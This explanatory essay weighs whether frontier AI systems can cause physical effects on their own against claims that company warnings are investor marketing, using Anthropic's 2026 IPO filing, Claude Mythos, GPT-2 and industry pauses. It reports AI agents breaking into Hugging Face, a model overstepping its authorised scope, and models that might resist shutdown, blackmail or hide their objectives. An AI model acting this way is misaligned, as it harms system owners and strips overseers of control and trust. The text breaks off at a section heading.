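# Whether Frontier AI Systems Can Control Physical Events on Their Own, or the Threat Is Investor Hype

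## The question, and how to weigh a warning from someone who profits by it

In the autumn of 2026, companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems were warning of catastrophe while preparing to sell shares. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, told prospective investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Some of its researchers had publicly given similar warnings, one of them when resigning. Critics saw these warnings as a sales pitch. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, told a conference in New Delhi in October that talk of wiping out humanity is "an effective tactic to convince investors", according to NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026).

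Both camps were arguing about many things, from lost jobs to human extinction. A narrower question, on which evidence already exists, is whether today's systems can cause physical events without human direction. The most quoted warnings do not address it directly. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, but that is a forecast about systems that mostly do not exist yet. Whether or not he is right, his forecast does not establish whether present systems can heat a room or open a valve without being told to.

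A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, together with the software that lets it act. The software matters as much as the model, because on its own a model only takes in text or images and produces text. The software turns some of that text into actions. For example, when the model writes a command to open a web page, the software opens the page and returns its contents to the model. An agent is an AI model run in a loop, where it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until it finishes the task or somebody stops it.

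### Access, competence and independence

Autonomous physical control means bringing about an intended physical effect without human direction. It requires access, competence and independence together. Access is a working connection from the AI system to something that moves, heats, switches or releases. Competence is the ability to produce the intended effect reliably once access exists. Independence is choosing or pursuing an action that no human asked for or approved. An effect is intended if the system's actions were aimed at it. An agent whose faulty code crashes a boiler and leaves the house cold does not meet the definition, because the effect was accidental. The definition does not require consciousness, malice or a large effect.

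Autonomous physical control requires access, competence and independence together. Suppose an agent that looks after a household's email and bills has a link to the thermostat and passes on whatever temperature the residents type, but confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit every other day. It has only access. If the agent had no link but understood the boiler well enough to hold every room to within half a degree, it could use that competence only to write a heating schedule when a resident asked for one, and somebody would have to enter it by hand. An agent with only independence might decide to heat the house when its orders were only to sort the email. The house would stay cold, because its command would be gibberish and there would be no link to carry it. The agent would have autonomous physical control, on a very small scale, only if it had the link, knew how to use it and raised the temperature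 when nobody wanted it raised.

Some cases are borderline. A thermostat switches the boiler on and off while everyone sleeps, but it isn't independent, because the residents chose the temperature and accepted the rule. It is harder to classify a case where the residents tell the agent to cut the heating bill and it shuts the boiler down in January. They asked for a lower bill but would never have approved this way of getting it. Under the definition above, the shutdown counts as independent, though it is a weaker example than an action that serves no instruction at all.

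Meeting one condition can also help an agent meet another. An agent skilled enough at breaking into computers could gain access that nobody gave it, so leaving it unconnected to the boiler is only as safe as the network around the boiler.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the material, economic or political conditions on which their scenarios depended. Most treated AI as a stand-alone agent whose abilities simply grow. The review was concerned more with chips, data centres and ownership than with AI systems' connections to physical equipment, and its literature search was run in September 2024, so the finding doesn't cover later technical tests. It is still relevant to the question of access, because a scenario that begins with an AI system already in charge of critical infrastructure assumes the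 connection that a sceptic would want demonstrated.

Independence also separates an AI system acting alone from a person using AI to do harm. Anthropic made this distinction in its share prospectus, which described both people who might use AI models to build deadly weapons and systems that could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Public discussion often blurs the two. In The National's *As Anthropic gets set for a stock market listing* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, illustrated the risks of AI with supermarket freezers in France that hackers had warmed up that October, spoiling the food. The episode is at most misuse if a person chose the target, however much of the work a machine did, and independent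 action if an AI agent chose it while carrying out an unrelated task. Likewise, when a researcher orders a model to attack a pump and the pump stops, the result is evidence of the model's access and competence, but not of its independence.

Ng distrusts the distinction because businesses have an incentive to plead that "my rogue AI did it". If somebody dents a wall with a hammer, he said, nobody blames the hammer. His suspicion is fair, and a good reason to ask what instructions an agent had before calling its conduct independent. But who should answer for an act is a separate question from who chose it. A dog's owner, for example, may owe damages for a bite that the owner neither ordered nor wanted.

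### Why a company warns, and whether it is right

The marketing argument is the claim that companies' warnings about dangerous AI serve to attract investors, customers or favourable rules. As it stands, this is a claim about why companies speak. People often use it to settle whether what the companies say is true, and the reasoning then runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies gain when people believe that their systems are dangerously powerful.
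2. AI companies say that their systems are dangerously powerful.
3. Therefore their systems are not dangerously powerful.

A warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it. Firms that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of house fires, but house fires are a real danger. People can also profit from dismissing a warning. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, has called the companies' fears a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. He too stands to gain from being believed, since alarm could slow chip sales. If a claim had to be false whenever the speaker profited from it, Huang and Anthropic would both have to be wrong about whether the danger is real, which is a contradiction.

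The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) lists three possible explanations for the insiders' warnings: they are badly wrong, they are exaggerating for the sake of relevance or funding, or they are right. It omits a fourth, that they want the funding and are also right. "Exaggerating" implies both a motive and an error, but someone can have the motive without making the error. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, allows for this possibility in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He regards the warnings as part of the sales effort, "intentional or not", but still holds that real risk and a lucrative share offering are "not mutually exclusive".

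Ng's position is stronger than an inference from motive alone, because he also makes a claim about the machines. He says "technology just doesn't work that way" and treats the recent incidents as engineering problems of the sort that aviation has learned to solve. That claim may be right, but it needs evidence about AI systems, and his account of the companies' motives provides none. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a campaign page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book arguing for a halt to the race to superhuman AI, makes a similar point from the opposite side. It argues that the danger's existence doesn't depend on whether talking about it is profitable, though the profit may be slight evidence about how far to trust chief executives. The page has its own cause to advance, but by its own reasoning that is no objection to its argument.

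Readers who cannot inspect the systems must decide whom to believe, and the people best placed to know mostly have a stake in the answer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that staff at the large companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, so they may be warning about progress that outsiders cannot observe. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), by contrast, argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it, and that most of their predictions have failed. Both can be right, since the same job often brings better information and a worse incentive. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked the general question of which experts one should trust, and Alexander Guerrero has since considered the case in which every available expert may have a bias or interests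 that differ from the listener's.

### How far a warning should move belief

The marketing argument is partly right. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is almost no evidence of danger. Profit is one reason a company might warn either way. The law is another, since a company that sells shares on Wall Street must disclose risks to investors, as Ortutay points out. But legal routine cannot fully explain Anthropic's wording. Wang and Soni (2026) observe in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that few companies, if any, have told investors that their technology might cause human extinction.

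Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes "next to nothing" exact. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

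Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener is 10% confident that a danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. The company would warn of the danger with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.6 if it is not, because warnings bring in money. A warning therefore multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises them to 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. Then a tester with nothing to gain examines the system and reports that the danger is real. The tester would report this with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it is not, a ratio of 8, so the odds rise to 12 to 9, or about 57%.

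Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose the danger is real in 100 of 1,000 cases. The company warns in 90 of those 100 and in 540 of the other 900, so the danger is real in 90 of its 630 warnings. The tester confirms 72 of the 90 true warnings and wrongly confirms 54 of the 540 false ones. The danger is therefore real in 72 of the 126 confirmed warnings, or about 57%.

| Illustrative evidence | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
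|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company warns | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Company warns, and would do so either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |
| Company from the first row stays silent | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 3% |
| Tester alone reports the danger | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 47% |
| Company warns and tester reports the danger | 0.72 | 0.06 | 12 | 57% |

The most cynical version of the marketing argument assumes that a company always warns. Its warning then leaves the listener's belief at the starting point of 10% rather than pushing it towards zero. A warning would count against the danger only if companies were more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. That is conceivable, since a firm with a truly hazardous product has reasons to keep quiet about it, but anyone who relies on this has to argue for it with more than a profit motive. The row on silence shows that if a company has every incentive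 to warn and says nothing, its silence shifts belief more than a warning would have.

Multiplying 1.5 by 8 is valid only if the two sources are independent once we fix whether the danger is real, meaning that the company's warning makes the tester's report neither more nor less likely. If the tester merely repeats the company's data, the report would have followed the warning whether or not the danger was real, so its ratio is 1 and belief should stay at 14%. The error grows quickly with the number of sources. Suppose ten employees each issue a warning with a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying all ten ratios takes a listener from 10% to above 86%. But if all ten formed their view at the same internal briefing and would have spoken up after it whether or not the danger was real, the correct figure is still about 14%. The same error is possible with outsiders who have no financial stake, because they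 may have read the same briefing.

What a speaker gives up can matter as well as what they say. A costly signal is a sacrifice that a speaker would be unlikely to make if the accompanying statement were false. For example, a shopkeeper who reports a gas leak and closes on the busiest Saturday of the year is more convincing than one who puts up a notice and keeps trading. The loss has to be real, not quietly recovered through publicity or later sales. Even then, it is mainly evidence that the speaker is sincere, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

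## How warnings of danger could bring AI companies money

Critics have described several ways that warnings of danger could earn an AI company money. The warnings may persuade investors that the company's product is powerful and worth funding. They may frighten customers into buying protection. They may also lead governments to write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Some of these claims have better evidence than others.

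### Danger as an advertisement for power

Serazio argues that investors will put up such large sums only for the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end human history. "If AI can wipe out civilization," he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails." Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the news site TechCrunch, made a similar point about reports of AI agents getting around their restrictions. According to ifeng's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), she suggested that companies disclosing such cases may be unintentionally showing off, since nobody worries about losing control of a weak model.

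A company's critics can also add to the hype about its products. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts but presents them as threats instead of promises. The linguist Emily Bender, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with the sociologist Alex Hanna, thinks AI's enthusiasts and those who predict doom both greatly overestimate what the machines can do. The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries more about the effect on the public. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she argues that people who come to see AI as a superior mind may lose confidence in their own ability to govern themselves. If so, they might leave the decisions to the companies.

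How well a warning attracts investors depends on the kind of danger it describes. Investors may be pleased to hear that a model can break into a computer network, because the same skill lets it do profitable work. They have less reason to welcome news that an agent went after a target nobody gave it, since customers want agents that follow instructions. The marketing argument therefore explains boasts about competence better than it explains admissions that agents did things nobody asked for. Sean O'Kane, another TechCrunch editor, made a related point in the same discussion. He thought the year's incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face, looked less like polished publicity than a sign that the companies don't fully understand how their models behave.

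Serazio also studied more than seventy commercials for AI products, and he names their themes as empowerment and efficiency, not menace. Advertisers offered ordinary people help with book clubs and children's fan letters. This narrows the audience that danger is supposed to appeal to, but it doesn't refute his argument, because a message that would put off a parent could still attract a fund manager.

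Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, suggests another mechanism in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. Admitting a weakness can make a speaker more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical listeners, and studies going back to the 1940s support this. In the best-known early experiment, Carl Hovland and his colleagues tried to convince American soldiers that the war against Japan would be long. Soldiers who had expected a short war changed their minds more when the broadcast included arguments for their own side. A company that admits its product's dangers may win trust in a similar way. But saying that a product might kill you is a much larger concession than any Hovland tested, and the effect may not hold for it.

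### What investors and customers would be paying for

In September, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) asked analysts and investors whether the warnings affected them. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said that the end of civilisation "isn't necessarily a question that comes up in our meetings". Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said that the focus was on the revenue these companies could earn. But he saw some use in the alarm because it brought attention, which is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public, and the roadshow is the tour it makes beforehand to attract investors.

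Sarma's answer weakens the argument that the warnings are marketing. If investors don't ask about catastrophe, warnings of it are unlikely to persuade them to buy, except by keeping the company's name in the news.

Peck also reports a more specific argument that if AI systems are powerful enough to threaten everyone, companies and governments will have to spend money on AI to defend themselves. AI spending that a finance director could otherwise cut in a bad year would then seem too risky to cut. There is some basis for this argument. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that attackers had already used AI to find vulnerabilities, write malware and evade detection. As an example, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it said that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, an Anthropic tool, against roughly 30 targets. A firm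 that reads this may well decide that it needs AI to defend itself.

This mechanism, however, works best if the danger is real, because customers would eventually stop paying for protection against attacks that never came. The extra spending would also benefit AI companies that had never warned anybody, while the company that gave the warning could face blame and lawsuits. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that advocacy organisations are already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Plaintiffs could cite a company's published warnings as evidence that it knew of the danger.

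Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Peck that some investors fear the warnings will lead the White House to take a piece of the company and dilute their holdings. Warnings then benefit investors only if they add more to the company's expected value than the added risk of a government stake takes away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that warnings raise a company's expected value by 4%, but also raise by 10 percentage points the chance that the government takes a fifth of it without paying. The expected loss is 2%, so investors still gain. If warnings raise that chance by 20 points, the gain and the loss cancel out.

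Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, found it "telling" that Anthropic's founder had put a number on the odds of disaster. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said 10% to 25%. As an investor, though, Malek was far more worried about an ordinary failure like that of CrowdStrike, which lost a good part of its market value after releasing a flawed software update. Anthropic's commitment to safety could also make its shares less attractive. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI, and that some investors might value the shares less for this reason.

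Interviews can't show how much a warning changes what investors will pay. Economists would normally use an event study, which takes the change in a company's share price just after an announcement, subtracts the change expected from the wider market's movement, and averages the result over many announcements. Anthropic had no listed shares until November 2026, so most of its warnings came too early for this method. Before then, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, gave a rougher measure of its value. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that their valuation of the company fell by about 4% on news of its third-quarter revenue. Their prices could in principle also respond to a warning. But companies often warn about a model in the same announcement that describes its abilities, so a rise in value might reflect the abilities alone. A resignation would be a cleaner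 test because it brings no new product with it.

### Rules that small rivals cannot afford

David Sacks, a technology entrepreneur who was the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors, Daily Sabah reported in June. Yann LeCun, the French AI researcher, has made a similar argument. The economic reasoning behind the accusation is sound. If tests and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with $40 million would spend half.

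The laws Anthropic has supported don't fit well with the theory that it wants regulation to crush its rivals. It endorsed California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that the governor signed in September 2025. That law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so most small rivals escape them. Other critics accuse Anthropic of trying to weaken regulation. The charges in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, include lobbying against independent agencies, whistleblower protections and enforcement before harm occurs. A company with that aim of crushing rivals would have little reason to resist such measures. None of this rules out a subtler version of Sacks's charge, that Anthropic wants rules close to its existing practice, strict enough to slow newcomers but not Anthropic.

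Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticising AI hype, thinks the companies have the general public in mind. He told reporters that their talk of slowing down "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to soothe a backlash against AI. The timing fits his view, since Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, counted warnings, new flagship models and confidential applications to sell shares from both companies within one fortnight in June. Anthropic's proposal at that time also committed it to little, because the company would suspend frontier development only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Daily Sabah described that condition as widely seen as almost impossible to meet soon.

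### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft filing on 1 June and published its prospectus on 26 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each and raising a record $81.3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at around $2 trillion. By 24 November they had closed at $81.91, below the offer price. OpenAI has not listed. Perez (2026), in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*, reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it was delaying a listing, and that Brockman said in November that it could be ready to list in 2027.

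In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of existential risk if people misuse, replicate or weaponise AI models or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also wrote that models could "resist shutdown" and even turn to "blackmail" to stay in operation. Nolan notes the company's admission that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". Anthropic also said that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic accident.

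It is unclear whether the risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing are a sales pitch. Long lists of risks are common in such filings, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News. David Hsu of the Wharton School thought this one was less ordinary because the company was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while conceding that safety might fall behind. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought that Anthropic had played the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound as much as possible like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing said little about the risks to everybody else.

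If talk of extinction attracted investors, the prospectus would be a natural place to dwell on it. Mowshowitz's reading therefore counts against the simplest form of the marketing argument, but only weakly, because lawyers shape a prospectus and exaggeration there can be as damaging as omission. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, made the more careful point in September that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing" for Anthropic to discuss, and had helped to set it apart from competitors. Discussing it became riskier once the same words went into a document that Anthropic's officers had to sign.

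The later fall in Anthropic's share price is weak evidence either way about whether AI is dangerous. The investors and analysts in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* blamed a wider sell-off in technology shares, doubts about AI profits, the large number of shares on sale and how the banks had distributed them.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text it received. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI published only a much smaller version, saying people might use the full one to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure and said it was not sure it was right. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

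By then OpenAI had commissioned research into how GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's output, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.07 for a version about a quarter of its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused it. Olson concludes that "nothing happened beyond stirring greater intrigue" about OpenAI's work.

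Nothing happened, and it seems more likely that OpenAI had overestimated the danger than that its delay averted it by giving people time to prepare. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full-size model, after estimating that it would cost about $50,000 in computing. Anyone could have used their copy for about two and a half months before OpenAI released the original.

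OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July, halfway through the staged release of GPT-2. This timing fits the argument that the warning was marketing, but it also fits the simpler explanation that investors saw a model write better than any before it and wanted a share in the next one. The episode is better evidence about OpenAI's judgement of the danger than about its motives. Amodei, an author of the GPT-2 paper, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, went on to co-found Anthropic. People who have raised one false alarm deserve closer questioning when they raise another. Still, GPT-2 could only write text, so its harmlessness is poor evidence about a system that can operate a computer.

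### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Seven years later Anthropic said that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous for general release. The model had found previously unknown flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software, some of which could let an intruder shut down or control machines. Anthropic gave access only to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, and set up Project Glasswing, in which technology firms would use the model to repair their software before attackers could exploit the flaws. Olson called the evidence "unsettling", but pointed out that outsiders could not judge how much of the warning was scaremongering without seeing the model.

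Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told BBC Future that month that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate, meaning how often the model reports a flaw in sound code. Without that rate, a buyer can't tell whether the tool saves work or adds to it. Suppose, for example, that 10 of the 10,000 functions in a large program contain a serious flaw. A tool finds 9 of them but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the sound functions, which is about 100. Only 9 of its roughly 109 reports are true, and an engineer has to check them all.

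Khlaaf's objection weakens the case for the model as a repair tool more than the claim that it is dangerous. An attacker can try a supposed flaw and move on if the attempt fails, and a working attack program proves that the flaw is real. Anthropic had published results from a test built around the Firefox browser, in which Mythos turned flaws into a fully working attack 72% of the time, against about 1% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the test left out some of the browser's important defences, and nearly all the successes relied on two flaws that Firefox's developers had since fixed. With those two removed, Mythos fully succeeded 4.4% of the time. That is still several times the older model's score with those flaws included, but a headline figure of 4.4% would have caused much less alarm.

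Critics also suggested that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and was describing a restriction it would have needed anyway as caution. Withholding a product is evidence that a company believes its own warning only if the company could otherwise have sold it. Anthropic was buying capacity on a large scale. That April it agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, and from May it signed deals worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, according to Hindustan Times' report on the prospectus. These contracts make the suggestion plausible but don't prove it, because a company expecting rapid growth would sign them whether or not it was short of capacity at the time. Even if Anthropic was short of capacity, the product could also have been dangerous.

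Outsiders later confirmed part of the claim. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos on simulated networks. An independent analysis found many of the same software flaws with much smaller models that anyone can download. That result makes Mythos look less exceptional and therefore less useful as an advertisement. It is also a safety concern, because Anthropic cannot restrict access to models that others have already released. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced where to look.

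The warning about GPT-2 in 2019 was a forecast about what readers might believe. With Mythos in 2026, Anthropic could point to flaws in specific programs, which software companies could check and fix. But Anthropic's researchers told the model to look for flaws and build attacks, so the results are evidence that it is competent, and perhaps that it has a way to gain access, but not that it can act independently.

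### Warnings that earn nothing

The fear of uncontrollable machines is older than any company now accused of promoting it. In 1951 Alan Turing said that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine might pursue a purpose its makers had not intended, and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that humanity's safety depended on the first ultraintelligent machine being docile. OpenAI began in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so their marketing could have borrowed the idea but didn't invent it. But these writers were discussing machines that nobody had built, so their warnings aren't evidence of what today's systems can do.

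Some recent warnings come from people who gave up jobs to make them. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak about the dangers without considering how it would affect the company. Other warnings are harder to classify. Elon Musk signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than the best then available, and launched a rival AI company a few months later.

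The worry within Anthropic also predates the share sale. The journalist Kevin Roose visited in 2023 and found that "dread was a dominant theme", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his website. Roose compared himself to a food writer at a fashionable restaurant whose kitchen staff wanted to talk only about food poisoning. Marketing can't be ruled out, because the staff knew they were talking to a reporter and the company was already raising private money, but dread would be an unusual way to advertise a product.

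Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, weeks before the prospectus appeared. He accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Anthony Ha, also of TechCrunch, distinguished him from executives who talk about risk, because he had given up his job over his views. NDTV reported in September that he also left before his equity had vested, meaning before the shares were fully his. With a listing so close, he may have given up a considerable sum. Marketing is a poor explanation for a warning from somebody who gives up a stake in the company it is supposed to enrich.

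A sincere warning can still be mistaken. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. He attributes the warnings to ideology, and suggests that people such as Altman and Amodei in some sense see themselves as prophets of a machine that will heal the world or destroy it. If he is right, many employees would believe what they say, and some would resign over it, whether or not the danger was real. Coxon's resignation is therefore strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, but much weaker evidence that AI is dangerous.

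### Pauses, a shelved model and a withdrawn promise

Companies can also respond to danger in ways that slow their own work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company took a two-week break from the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful actions. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

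In late September OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India. It would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

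A delay gives competitors time to catch up, and a shelved model earns nothing. But the earlier GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, so OpenAI lost only the extra business that a better model would have brought. Brockman said that annualised revenue grew 70% in the third quarter, which covers the August pause and the first days of the September one. The August pause therefore did not stop sales from growing fast. OpenAI also had another reason to pause, because a company whose agents have broken into somebody else's computers needs to show regulators and courts that it has responded, whatever it believes about the long-term risk.

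Even so, the shelved release is hard to explain as advertising. OpenAI's reason was that the product did not reliably stay within its limits, which is the sort of danger that puts customers off. A company with a model that stayed within its limits would be unlikely to invent this defect and give up a launch over it. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI saw unauthorised behaviour in its own tests, but not that the behaviour extended to anything physical.

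The delay to OpenAI's share offering is a weaker signal. Altman linked it to safety, according to *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026). Yet Brockman later described the company's first two quarters of 2026 as "pretty rough" in the business market. A company recovering from a poor half-year would benefit from waiting for better figures, and citing safety would be less embarrassing than citing poor results.

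Anthropic's record offers evidence on both sides. In February the US government ordered its agencies to stop using the company's technology after Anthropic refused to allow uses including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Losing such a large customer is a real cost, though the dispute was about what people might do with the models, not what the models might do on their own. In the same month Anthropic dropped a costly promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rulebook that ties development to safety measures. The policy had committed the company to pausing if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

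After withdrawing the promise, Anthropic could issue warnings without having to act on them while a rival was close behind. The company may still believe the danger is real. A developer that feared AI and expected its rivals to continue regardless might refuse to stop alone, reasoning that a pause would give the lead to somebody less careful. But a developer interested only in money would give the same explanation. Readers can't tell from the policy which motive is behind it, so they should give the warnings less weight than they could while the promise stood.

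In September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as a refusal to slow down alone. On the day of the listing, though, Amodei promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety requires, and that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. Public shareholders will have little power to make him keep or break that promise, because one share held by a company of the seven founders carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The promise will become a costly signal if Anthropic one day holds back a model it could profitably have sold while a competitor releases one.

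Executives who play down the danger also have a financial stake. When Jensen Huang made a surprise return to Nvidia in November, enthusiasm about what it meant for AI construction gave the Nasdaq index its best day since April 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta develops its own models and would lose time in a slowdown, implied in September that the industry did not need one. But he also said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His admission carries more weight than his reassurance because he profits when people are less worried about AI.

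## How earlier technology booms rose and fell

Some people who distrust warnings about AI argue from history rather than motive, pointing out that investors and journalists have been wildly excited about new technologies before and that the excitement usually collapsed. The best-known version of this argument is the hype cycle, the supposed pattern in which expectations of a technology overshoot, collapse and then recover to a realistic level. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the American technology advisory firm Gartner, drew it as a curve in 1995. If AI is near the top of that curve, the warnings might be one more symptom of the overshoot.

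### The hype cycle, stage by stage

The cycle begins with a trigger, which can be a breakthrough, a public demonstration or just a press release, according to *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003). At this stage there are usually no products to buy, only laboratory prototypes. Expectations rise as journalists speculate about what the technology will do to business and society. The first products then appear, and they are expensive and hard to use. In 2002, for example, a Bluetooth headset cost $200, though its makers expected the chip inside to eventually cost them about $5.

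Early in a technology's life, investors have few good measures of its performance, so they rely on their expectations. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, describe how widely shared expectations become a common point of reference for companies, funders and researchers. Each can then point to the others as a reason to join in.

Many investors can put money into a worthless technology even when each of them acts sensibly, through what economists call an information cascade. Suppose a technology is as likely to be good as worthless, and each investor privately receives a report that is right two times in three. The first investor gets a favourable report and buys. The second sees this, also gets a favourable report and buys. The odds that the technology is good are now 4 to 1. The third gets an unfavourable report, which only halves the odds to 2 to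 1, and so buys anyway. The fourth learns nothing from the third's purchase, because the third would have bought with either report, and every later investor is in the same position. A hundred investors may therefore buy on the strength of two reports, and even if the technology is worthless, there is a 1 in 9 chance that both reports are favourable.

Linden and Fenn observe that venture capitalists who invested early may want to sell at the peak. By then the first products are failing in public. Newspapers that praised the technology turn against it, and suppliers merge or go bankrupt. At the bottom of the curve, fewer than 5% of the intended users have adopted the technology. If it recovers, suppliers bring out second and third versions that work better, customers learn what the technology is good for, and adoption reaches about 30% as it enters the mainstream. Otherwise, people abandon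 it.

### Whether technologies follow the curve

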